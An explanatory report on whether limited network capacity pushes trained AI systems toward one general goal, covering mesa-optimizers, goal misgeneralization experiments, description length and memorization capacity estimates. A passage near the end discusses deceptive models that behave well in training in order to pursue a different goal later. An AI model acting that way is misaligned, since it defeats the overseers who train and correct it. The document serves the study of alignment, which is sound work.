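# Does limited model capacity push AI systems toward general rules rather than special-case goals?

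## The question, and what capacity, rules and goals mean

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the network does well on a set of tasks. Many different parameter settings can do equally well. For example, one network may learn a single procedure that covers every task, while another with the same training score stores a separate response for each kind of task. This difference matters for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intended, because the two networks can behave very differently in situations that training did not include.

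One argument predicts that a network trained on varied tasks will learn a general rule that covers them all, because its capacity is limited and separate responses would quickly fill it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out an early version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The same reasoning suggests that a capable AI system will end up with one general goal rather than many narrow ones. Whether that is right depends on several claims about networks, most of which researchers can test separately, and on the meaning of a few terms that authors use differently.

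### One maze and two contrasts

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In the training mazes every door is red, and the example also requires that nothing else is. An agent with the goal "go to doors" therefore earns the same reward in training as one with the goal "go to red things". The two behave differently only in a maze that has both blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

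An agent could also score perfectly by memorizing the sequence of turns to the exit for each maze. It would need no concept of doors or redness, but it would not know the route through a new maze. Real agents can come close to this. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect objects on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes. The agents reached the maximum training reward on every set, but those trained on only 10 mazes did badly on new ones. The researchers then randomly assigned a reward or a penalty to each object, so that no rule could predict which ones to collect. Agents trained on the small sets still scored near the maximum, which they can only have done by memorizing. Overfitting can persist with far more than 10 training levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov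 and colleagues (2018) found a substantial gap between scores on familiar and new levels of the video game CoinRun whenever agents had trained on fewer than 4,000 levels.

Discussions often merge two distinctions that the maze example shows, between general rules and special cases and between what the designer intended and what he didn't. A general rule is a single procedure or goal that yields the right behaviour across many kinds of case. "Go to doors" is general and intended, while "go to red things" is just as general but unintended. A store of routes is a collection of special cases, but it does everything the designer wanted if the agent is only ever run in the training mazes. An agent might also have learned to aim for the end of any long corridor, because the door was there in some of the training mazes. That aim is both narrow and unintended. A goal like this, active or useful only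 in a narrow range of situations, is a special-case goal. A kludge is a collection of special-case goals and habits that together score well in training.

A learned rule can be general and still be wrong. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position. It easily classified new pictures from the same source, so it had not memorized its examples, but it did no better than chance once the shapes moved to other corners. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. Unlike memorization, a shortcut works on new data like the training data, but it fails on data of a different kind, where the intended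 rule would still work.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report an experiment similar to the red-door maze in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, and found that a general preference for colour over shape did not fully explain such choices. Computers encode yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents went for the gem and others for the line, although their training runs differed only in the random seed, the number that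 determines a network's starting parameters and the selection of training levels. Most of these agents navigated competently, but the training data did not determine which rule they would follow in the new mazes.

### Policies, goals and proxies

A policy is a function that describes all of an agent's behaviour by giving the probability of each possible action in each situation. In the formal work on this subject, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent can take. A policy is optimal for a goal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines policies and goals this way. The store of routes and the red-seeking agent are different policies, but in the training mazes both are optimal for the goal of reaching doors.

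The base objective is the reward or loss by which training selects the model. In the maze, this is the reward of 1 for reaching a door. The trained model may contain this objective, a different one, or none. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by an objective it represents internally. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, and that behaviour alone cannot establish it. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle but does not search for anything.

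"The agent's goal" can mean either the objective that the agent's behaviour appears to serve (the behavioural sense) or an objective that its network represents and uses (the internal sense). An agent that reliably reaches red things has the goal "red" in the behavioural sense, whether it plans routes to red objects or turns towards red pixels by reflex. Most experiments measure behaviour, but arguments about limited capacity depend on the internal sense, because a goal can take up space in a network only if the network represents it.

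A proxy goal is one that coincided with the intended goal in training but is not the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that an environment fails to distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such an environment can never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. Every red-door maze is like this. A maze with a blue door and a red vase would distinguish the two goals, because some policies that are optimal for "red" would lose reward in it.

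Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes in a new environment. The first is that the path came from an agent pursuing some reward function, and the second is that it came from a "device", a fixed policy with no reward function behind it. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its paths more probable than the second does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform well. This definition does not require the model to have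 an internal goal.

One of their cases involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknown variables, Gopher asked what 6 was. It could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

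Neither the reward nor the instruction was at fault in any of these cases. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly written specification because it can arise even when the feedback during training is correct throughout. It also differs from plain incompetence, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization, as when an agent that has stored one route per maze walks into walls in a new maze. An agent needs some general skills before it can competently pursue the wrong goal, so Langosco and colleagues list training diverse enough to produce robust skills among the prerequisites of goal misgeneralization. Without such training, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions.

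### Three senses of capacity

In this report, "capacity" means how much a model can represent or store. This definition covers at least three quantities, and an argument that switches between them can seem stronger than it is.

A model's expressive capacity is the range of functions it could compute under different settings of its parameters. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the formula ax² + bx + c. Whatever values the parameters a, b and c take, the graph is a parabola or a straight line, never a cubic curve.

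Storage capacity is the largest amount of information, measured in bits, that a model can hold about any dataset after training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this definition and estimated capacity by training language models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so every correct prediction has to come from memory. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a maze route of 20 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 40 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters could store about 90,000 such routes, if it needed no room for recognizing the mazes or for anything else. All capacity figures in this report refer to storage in this sense.

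Effective complexity is the complexity that a particular trained model actually uses. The formula of Hu and colleagues can express a parabola, but with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 it gives the straight line x + 1. Their survey cites several studies in which trained networks were far simpler than their architecture allowed. A model's output also does not show how much storage the model has used. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the 31-digit value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them, or it may have learned to multiply.

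The argument from limited room is mainly about storage. But Hubinger and colleagues use "model capacity" for both the range of algorithms that training can find and the hard limit that a model's size puts on complexity. More capacity has opposite effects in these two senses, because a wider range of algorithms is more likely to include a sophisticated general procedure, while a looser size limit weakens the pressure to compress.

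### Description length

Calling a general rule "simpler" than a list of special cases usually means that it has a shorter description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, policy or goal in a given language.

There are 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The answers run from 0 to 18, so each fits in five bits, and a table of all the answers in a fixed order takes 500 bits. The rule for addition can be much shorter. In the programming language Python, the instruction print(a+b) has ten characters, or 80 bits at eight bits per character. For all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, the table grows to 10,000 entries of eight bits each, or 80,000 bits, while the rule stays at 80 bits. The table is a memorizing solution, which stores the training cases one by one, and the rule is a generalizing solution, which captures the process that produced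 them.

A learner that favours short descriptions chooses from a small set of rules. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, at most 2 to the power of k rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. An idealized learner of this kind picks the rule with the shortest description from all the rules that fit the data. Real training doesn't do this explicitly, but any tendency it has to favour rules with short descriptions is called simplicity bias.

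These lengths depend on the language used. The rule for addition took 80 bits because Python already has a plus sign. In a language that can only compare and copy digits, the rule would have to include how to add and when to carry, and for 100 sums the table might well be shorter. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) states that an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is as good as any computable measure of description length up to an additive constant. The constant is roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. It hardly matters for a vast table, but it can easily determine which of two short rules, such as "go to doors" and "go to red things", is shorter. Yang and colleagues point out that two languages can give similar guarantees for new data of the familiar kind and still select rules that disagree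 elsewhere. For a neural network, the relevant language is whatever its architecture and training procedure make easy to represent, and no one can determine that from the length of an English phrase.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument takes the following form.

1. **Capacity is scarce.** A network does not have room to store a separate response, or a separate goal, for everything that training rewards.
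2. **Diverse tasks make special cases expensive.** Task diversity is the number and variety of distinct tasks in the training data. Each further kind of task adds an entry to a list of special cases, while the description of a general rule stays about the same length.
3. **Training prefers the cheaper solution.** Among the solutions that do about equally well on the training tasks, it tends to arrive at one with a short description.
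4. **The cheaper solution is a general rule.** It is not, for instance, a well-compressed kludge, or a rule for most cases with a list of exceptions attached.
5. **What holds for algorithms holds for goals.** If training replaces a table of sums with a rule for adding, it will also replace many special-case goals with one general goal.

The conclusion is that a network with limited capacity, trained on diverse tasks, will tend to have a single general goal. Both "go to red things" and "go to doors" would fit this conclusion equally well.

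A reader can reject some of the argument's premises and keep others. If training favors short descriptions for reasons unrelated to capacity, a network with plenty of spare capacity might still learn the rule for addition, and limited capacity would matter much less than the argument implies. A network might also have very little capacity but face tasks with little in common, in which case even the most compact solution would be a long list of special cases. The step from algorithms to goals is a separate premise, and someone could accept the whole argument about addition and mazes but still doubt that a goal is something a network stores in one place.

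## The original argument from task diversity and compression

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a learned optimizer, which searches for good actions while it runs, or a network of fixed heuristics. They gave two main reasons to expect an optimizer. First, tuning heuristics for many different tasks leaves less training effort for each, whereas a single search procedure can work on all of them. Second, a procedure for finding good actions often has a much shorter description than a list of those actions. Only the second argument involves limited capacity.

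### Dividing a training budget among tasks

The diversity argument rests on a simple mathematical model that measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves a set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training supplies P bits in total, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment consists of N instances, such as N different mazes, and each one requires a completely different policy to succeed.

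Training can use its P bits in two ways. It can tune the network's responses to each instance, in which case every instance gets only one Nth of the effort. It can also build a procedure that searches for good actions at run time, that is, whenever someone uses the trained model. If a procedure that contributes x bits of search costs f(x) bits to build, then P − f(x) bits remain for tuning, and the total for each instance is

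(P − f(x))/N + x.

Only the tuning term is divided by N, because the model can apply all of its search to whichever instance it faces. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the x that maximizes this sum, with f(x) no greater than P.

Adding search increases the second term and reduces the first. If one more bit of search takes f′(x) bits to build, each instance gains one bit of search and loses f′(x)/N bits of tuning. Building more search therefore gives a net gain as long as f′(x) is less than N. The threshold is N because a bit of search helps in all N instances, while a bit of tuning helps in only one.

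The paper leaves f unspecified and gives no numbers. Suppose P is 10,000 bits and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. Then f′(x) = 2x, and the best choice is x = N/2, up to a maximum of x = 100, which uses all 10,000 bits.

| Instances (N) | Search (x) | Cost of building it | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Share from search | Total with no search |
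|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 40% | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 50 |

With 10 instances, search hardly matters, and the total for each instance is about 1,000 bits. With 200, search supplies the whole total, which is twice what tuning alone could achieve but only 100 bits per instance. Search therefore takes over mainly because each instance gets so little tuning. If doing well in a maze took 300 bits, an agent with this budget would fail in the more diverse environments with or without search.

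More training has the opposite effect to more diversity. If P rises to 100,000 while N stays at 100, the best x is still 50, but tuning supplies 975 bits per instance, so the share from search drops from 40% to about 5%.

The formula does not include the size of the network. The same tradeoff would apply to a network with unlimited storage, since the scarce resource is training effort. A related argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, doesn't depend on network size either. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Shah regards it as simple and inefficient, so he expects that a system trained on a huge variety of tasks would need a learned optimizer inside it to do any sophisticated learning. Neither argument gives a reason to think that a smaller network would be more likely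 to learn a general procedure than a larger one trained for equally long.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that many of its assumptions are questionable. P is also hard to measure. On *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum post version of this part of the paper, one commenter asked how many times gradient descent halves the space it searches. Another suggested measuring what fraction of all possible parameter settings would do at least as well as the trained network. If the fraction were one in 1,024, training would have supplied 10 bits. The second commenter admitted that this isn't strictly well defined, because parameters vary continuously. The numbers in the table therefore illustrate how the trade-off works but can't predict when a real network would start to search.

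The result depends heavily on the assumption that each instance needs a completely distinct policy. Suppose that 200 mazes fall into 10 families, and that one policy works for every maze in a family. Then N is effectively 10, and search supplies 0.5% of the total instead of all of it. According to a footnote in the post, N is vague because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. A commenter on the post gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. When tasks overlap like this, training on one helps with others, and adding tasks can make tuning more worthwhile.

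The same assumption leaves out many general rules. The rule for addition, for example, covers every sum without search because all sums have the same structure. No such rule exists in the toy model, so the only alternatives are separate responses and search. Even if the toy model is right about those two, we can't infer from it what a network would do when a general rule without search is available.

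A further assumption is that f does not depend on N, so a search procedure is equally hard to build however varied the environment is. The stated justification was that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. One commenter thought this "blatantly false" for any realistic optimizer, since efficient search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of links is very hard in general, but easy if the links are all one-way and never form a loop. An optimizer that uses this shortcut must have the knowledge built in, and a more varied environment may require more such knowledge. One author agreed that f could not be completely independent of the environment and softened the footnote. The author still expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and the commenter strongly disagreed.

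Suppose that the cost is N times x²/100, which equals x² when N is 100 but grows with the number of instances. The best x is then 50 for every N up to 400 and falls after that, reaching 25 when N is 1,600. Search still supplies a growing share of the total (67% at N = 200) because each instance gets less tuning. But greater diversity no longer produces more powerful search, which was a large part of the original conclusion.

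The formula also assumes that training can produce any amount of search that fits within the model's capacity, but gradient descent needs a path of small changes along which performance improves more or less steadily. Hubinger and colleagues note that a search procedure might bring no benefit until a significant portion of it is in place. Suppose that any search requires a further 2,500 bits on top of x². Search is then worth building only when N is greater than 100, and even then a process that takes only steps with an immediate benefit might never develop it.

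### One long maze

The compression argument starts from the claim that training tends to favour policies with short descriptions. When a task requires complicated behaviour, a policy can have a short description only if it uses some structure in the task. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives a maze and must output a path through it, but is trained on only one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would have a long description, whereas an algorithm that finds a path through any maze would have a fairly short one. If training selects strongly for short descriptions, it might therefore produce an agent that can solve all mazes.

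At two bits per move, a list of the moves in a 10,000-move route takes roughly 20,000 bits. A maze-solving program of 300 characters takes roughly 2,400 bits, at eight bits per character, so it is shorter than the list for any route of more than about 1,200 moves. The program can be this short because it reads the maze from its input instead of storing it.

The paper argues that the effect should be strongest when tasks differ greatly in detail but share high-level features, though the argument doesn't require diverse tasks. Chess, Go and shogi have vast numbers of possible positions, but a program can play all three well with one strategy, looking ahead through possible moves and using rules of thumb to decide which ones to examine. Random labels have no shared pattern for a network to compress. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search because a few simple rules give perfect play.

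The toy model therefore requires tasks whose solutions differ, while the compression argument requires tasks that share some structure. A large collection of mazes meets both conditions, because the routes differ but one method finds them all. Sums meet only the second. A collection of unrelated tasks might meet only the first, and then even the shortest policy could be little better than a list of separate solutions.

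A short general procedure also need not be an optimizer. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, a person can always reach the exit by keeping one hand on the wall. This rule doesn't compare routes, and it may well be shorter to describe than a search program. The compression argument therefore supports general rules more directly than it supports learned optimizers.

The way problems break into parts may be a further reason to expect search, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022). Someone planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to Sacramento. The same procedure can solve both problems if it accepts any destination as an input. A network would need to store this procedure only once and could reuse it for every smaller problem. Wall-following has no comparable use outside mazes,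 so in a sufficiently varied environment the longer but reusable procedure could take up less capacity overall.

### The two roles of capacity

Hubinger and colleagues describe three possible sources of a preference for short descriptions. Designers can introduce this preference deliberately, for instance by penalizing large parameters or sharing parameters between parts of a network. The architecture may also make simple functions easier to learn. The third source is the hard limit set by a model's size. Training that selects for performance will "squeeze out" as much performance as that limit allows, which favours compressed policies. This is the original argument that limited capacity leads to general rules.

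However, they expect larger models to be more likely to contain a learned optimizer, because training can find more algorithms. A simple case shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an agent must solve 1,000 mazes, each route takes 40 bits to store, and the 2,400-bit program solves them all. Suppose also that the network needs no room for anything else.

- With room for 2,000 bits, the network cannot hold the program. The best it can do is to store 50 routes.
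- With room for 10,000 bits, it can hold either 250 routes or the program, which solves four times as many mazes.
- With room for 100,000 bits, it can hold the program or all 1,000 routes. Both score perfectly, and the size limit gives training no reason to prefer the program.

The size limit favours the general procedure only in the middle case, because the smallest network is too small to implement it and the largest is under no pressure to find it. The paper does not estimate where real networks fall in this range. It does give one reason the pressure on them may be weaker than the pressure on animals, which is that evolution has to specify a brain indirectly through DNA, whereas training sets each parameter directly.

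The forum post treats these two effects separately. It uses "algorithmic range" for the variety of algorithms that training can find, and lists the size limit elsewhere as one source of simplicity bias. A commenter pointed out that range and capacity are different. A lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each input, can have high capacity but very little range. One of the authors replied that "algorithmic range" was meant slightly more broadly, to cover the kinds of general procedure a model can learn, but that the two were "basically the same thing". The authors had already adopted "model capacity" in the paper to avoid confusing machine learning researchers.

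That reply doesn't deal with the lookup table. More rows give a table more storage without bringing it any closer to search, and the paper states that a tabular model will never be a learned optimizer. A recurrent network can carry out long computations without more parameters because it reuses the same ones at each step. A designer could therefore increase range while keeping storage scarce, and the argument would be strongest under those conditions. Making a network larger may increase both range and storage, in which case the argument gives no clear prediction.

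Another exchange under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* concerned networks with plentiful capacity. The paper suggests that a network would have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. A commenter thought that a very large bundle of heuristics would be enough, given sufficient capacity and training, and that enlarging a network that did search might lead the same training process to produce one that didn't. The discussion turned to AlphaZero, a program that combines a trained network with a search procedure written by its designers. One of the paper's authors believed the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. The author also suspected that the network was already doing some search internally, though its playing strength wasn't enough to settle whether it was.

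A third participant described a game in which heuristics seem useless. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns the player adds an A or a B, and a cryptographic function scrambles the result. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. A program can easily try all 1,024 sequences of choices, but a lookup table would need an entry for every possible starting string. The commenter who had defended heuristics accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, a term they did not yet know how to define. So no feasible amount of storage can replace search on some tasks, though a larger network could well do without search on others. Nobody in the discussion could tell in advance which kind a given task was.

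Hubinger soon stopped relying on the limit on model size. Posting as evhub (2019) in *Inductive biases stick around*, he rejected the idea that simplicity stops mattering as models grow. He claimed that, among models that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones can generalize better because they are in some sense simpler. If so, the pressure to compress comes from the training process rather than from limited capacity. Shah doubted that the evidence for this claim held in most realistic settings. He also thought the claim unnecessary, because he expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data anyway. Both kept the same conclusion, but Shah's argument still depends on limited capacity.

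In the same discussion, John Maxwell questioned whether training favours the kind of simplicity the argument needs. He distinguished functions that have short descriptions from smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with their input. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, while a random walk can be smooth but take many bits to write down. If gradient descent favours smoothness, the policies it finds may be compressible without resembling a search procedure.

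### The cost of running time

An agent with a stored route can look up its next move in one step, while a search program may have to examine thousands of squares before its first move. Description length doesn't measure this difference, which matters whenever computation is limited.

Hubinger and colleagues recognized that a penalty on running time would work against learned optimizers, because it would be better to work out useful heuristics in advance, during training, and store them. They speculated that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a learned optimizer. A circuit here is a set of simple logical operations with no loops, so its size is the total number of operations in the computation.

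Hubinger's follow-up, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, considers whether developers could make models safer by selecting for speed. A deceptive model behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later, so it must spend time checking whether training is over, and selecting for speed might eliminate it. Hubinger concluded that this is not guaranteed. If the fastest way to solve some natural tasks is to run a learning process, and that process produces deceptive behaviour on some task, then there is also a natural task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively. If both conditions hold, favouring fast programs would not by itself rule out harmful optimizers.

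Ordinary training doesn't usually reward a network for finishing early. But a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of computation before each output, and whatever it uses for search is unavailable for other purposes. A network without loops also needs separate parameters each time it repeats a step, whereas a program can repeat an instruction a thousand times without getting longer. The 2,400-bit maze solver might therefore be far longer when written as such a network, while the list of turns might stay about the same length. Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to save and recall intermediate results to ease this constraint. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has some of this ability.

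Commenters on Wentworth's post also disagreed about the extra computation that search requires. Ivan Vendrov, who had previously argued that gradient descent does not select for internal search, wrote that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting search despite the extra computation, because general methods exist for making it efficient. For example, a maze solver can ignore the walls, measure the straight-line distance to the exit, and explore the most promising squares first. But Vendrov still rejected the compression argument for current networks. Many training procedures include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and he thought this favours small parameter values rather than short descriptions. On his view, a network might learn to search because search works well, with little influence from limited capacity.

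### A general method can serve many goals

Even if both arguments are correct, they show only that training tends to produce a general method. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger describes a variant of the red-door maze in which a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze but not in later ones. An agent that learned to reach the exit would behave the same way in training as one that learned to reach the arrow, so he concludes that what the agent learns depends on which internal structures training happens to favour.

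Compression favors the maze solver over a list of 10,000 moves much more strongly than it favors one destination over another. Most of the solver's 2,400 bits would encode how to find paths, and only a few would specify the destination, so replacing "exit" with "green arrow" would hardly change its length.

A general method also does not imply that there is only one goal. The search procedure that johnswentworth describes is useful because it accepts different goals as inputs. A network could have one such procedure and a list of special-case goals to feed into it, each for a different kind of situation. Fifty goals of 40 bits each would take 2,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the list would fit into fewer than 600 parameters.

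## How much a network can store, and whether that limit binds on goals

Fifty narrow goals would fit into fewer than 600 parameters if each parameter stores 3.6 bits, a measured figure, and each goal takes 40 bits, a guess. The argument's first premise is that a network has no room for a separate response or a separate goal for everything training rewards. This is clearly true of responses to ordinary text but probably false of goals, although goals may compete for things other than storage.

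### Counting bits with random strings

The figure of 3.6 bits comes from models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, the units of text a language model processes, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits, and no rule can compress it.

After training, the researchers calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings with the model's help. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a compression program can use these probabilities to assign short codes to likely tokens. An untrained model gives all 2,048 tokens about the same probability, so each one still takes 11 bits. If training raises the probability of the correct token to one half, that token takes only 1 bit, so the model holds 10 bits about it. The total reduction over the dataset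 is the amount memorized.

Models memorized a dataset completely if it was small enough. On larger datasets, the total amount they memorized levelled off, and the researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity rose roughly in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter settings that store the most.

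The same researchers then used web text, which does have patterns to learn. Memorization of individual passages grew with the dataset until the data exceeded the model's capacity. Beyond that point, memorization fell and the models began to do better on new text. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples, and that this leads to generalization. The argument that limited capacity favors general rules depends on this effect. The turning point also varied with the model's size, as one would expect if capacity caused it. However, a larger dataset also contains more evidence about the patterns of English, so a model with spare capacity might have improved too.

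Experiments with facts give somewhat lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Storing these five attributes takes about 47 bits per person. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

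In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could memorize a given set of random facts. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, these networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. They also tried facts with a regularity, such as "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling". Smaller networks could memorize these, but only when the researchers carefully tuned training settings such as weight decay. With basic tuning, the regular facts needed networks just as large as the random ones did. Limited capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that training will compress facts that could be compressed.

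*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports the lowest estimate, 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, measured on random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of modular arithmetic, uses the random-data method of Morris and colleagues and reports 0.785 bits per parameter, which is in the same range.

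### Room for text and room for goals

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. They estimate that data at around 7 terabytes, which is nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity.

Text compresses well, so a fairer comparison uses its compressed size. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, training text usually contains around 1 bit per token that a language model cannot predict. The 15 trillion tokens would come to about 15 trillion bits, still 500 times what the model can store. A model of this size can't store its training text, so it has to learn patterns or do without most of the detail.

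Goals need far less room. If a network had 10,000 special-case goals of 1,000 bits each, they would need 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, in total. The table shows the share of an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity that they would fill under each estimate.

| Material used to measure capacity | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion parameters | Share taken by 10,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
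| Random tokens | 3.6 | 29 billion bits | 0.035% |
| Random facts | 2.0–2.2 | 16–18 billion bits | 0.06% |
| Biographies, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 16 billion bits | 0.06% |
| Biographies, 100 presentations | 1 | 8 billion bits | 0.13% |
| Random binary sequences | 0.5–1 | 4–8 billion bits | 0.13–0.25% |

The assumptions about goals matter much more here than the choice of estimate, which makes little difference. It also makes little difference that Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models at least 400 times smaller.

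One assumption is that each goal takes 1,000 bits. At 1 bit per token, that is enough to store several hundred words of English, which seems generous for "go to red things". But the description can be this short only if the network already has a way to detect red things and a way to reach them. If every goal needed its own perception and planning, each could take far more bits. Ten thousand goals would fill the model if each took 2.9 million bits, the capacity of about 800,000 parameters.

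The number of goals also matters. Suppose a situation has 20 features, each present or absent, and every combination calls for an unrelated goal. Storing those roughly one million goals would take a billion bits, or 3.6% of capacity. With 25 features there would be 34 million goals, which would no longer fit. Limited capacity therefore rules out a separate goal for every distinguishable situation, but it leaves room for thousands of goals that each cover a broad class of situations, and a kludge could consist of goals like these.

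The calculation also treats the 10 million bits as available, although the training text could fill the whole model many times over. In a full network, storing the goals would displace other information, equivalent here to the attributes of about 210,000 invented people. Storing them would still improve the training score if they helped more than those facts did. Even in a full network, 10,000 goals would take up little of its capacity, so limited storage does little to push training toward replacing them with one.

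### How much information reinforcement learning supplies

A network can only learn a goal if training provides information about it. Developers usually train a language model on text first (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to improve its performance on tasks such as mathematics. The usual reinforcement learning methods, called policy gradients, let the model attempt a problem and then make the choices in successful attempts more likely.

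Thinking Machines estimate that each attempt, however long, supplies only about one bit of information about which behaviour earns reward. The parameter update is the direction that would make the attempt more probable, multiplied by the advantage, a single number that measures how good the reward was compared with other attempts. The direction depends on the model and the attempt, not on the reward, so all the update's information about which behaviour earns reward comes from the advantage. If an attempt can only be right or wrong, that is at most about one bit.

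In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. The researchers compared ordinary training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest LoRA version added 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, and the model learned as well as it did with ordinary training. At 2 bits per parameter, the added parameters could hold almost 20 times as much information as the rewards supplied.

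The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a much longer training run of 5.3 million attempts, whose rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits. That is about half of what 10,000 goals would need at 1,000 bits each, but it would fill less than 0.02% of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. The information in the rewards would therefore limit the number of goals learned this way long before storage did.

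Each attempt supplies at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate an attempt supplies about 0.47 bits, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing. Thinking Machines restrict the estimate to policy gradients because other methods could supply more, for example by also training the model to predict what it will observe.

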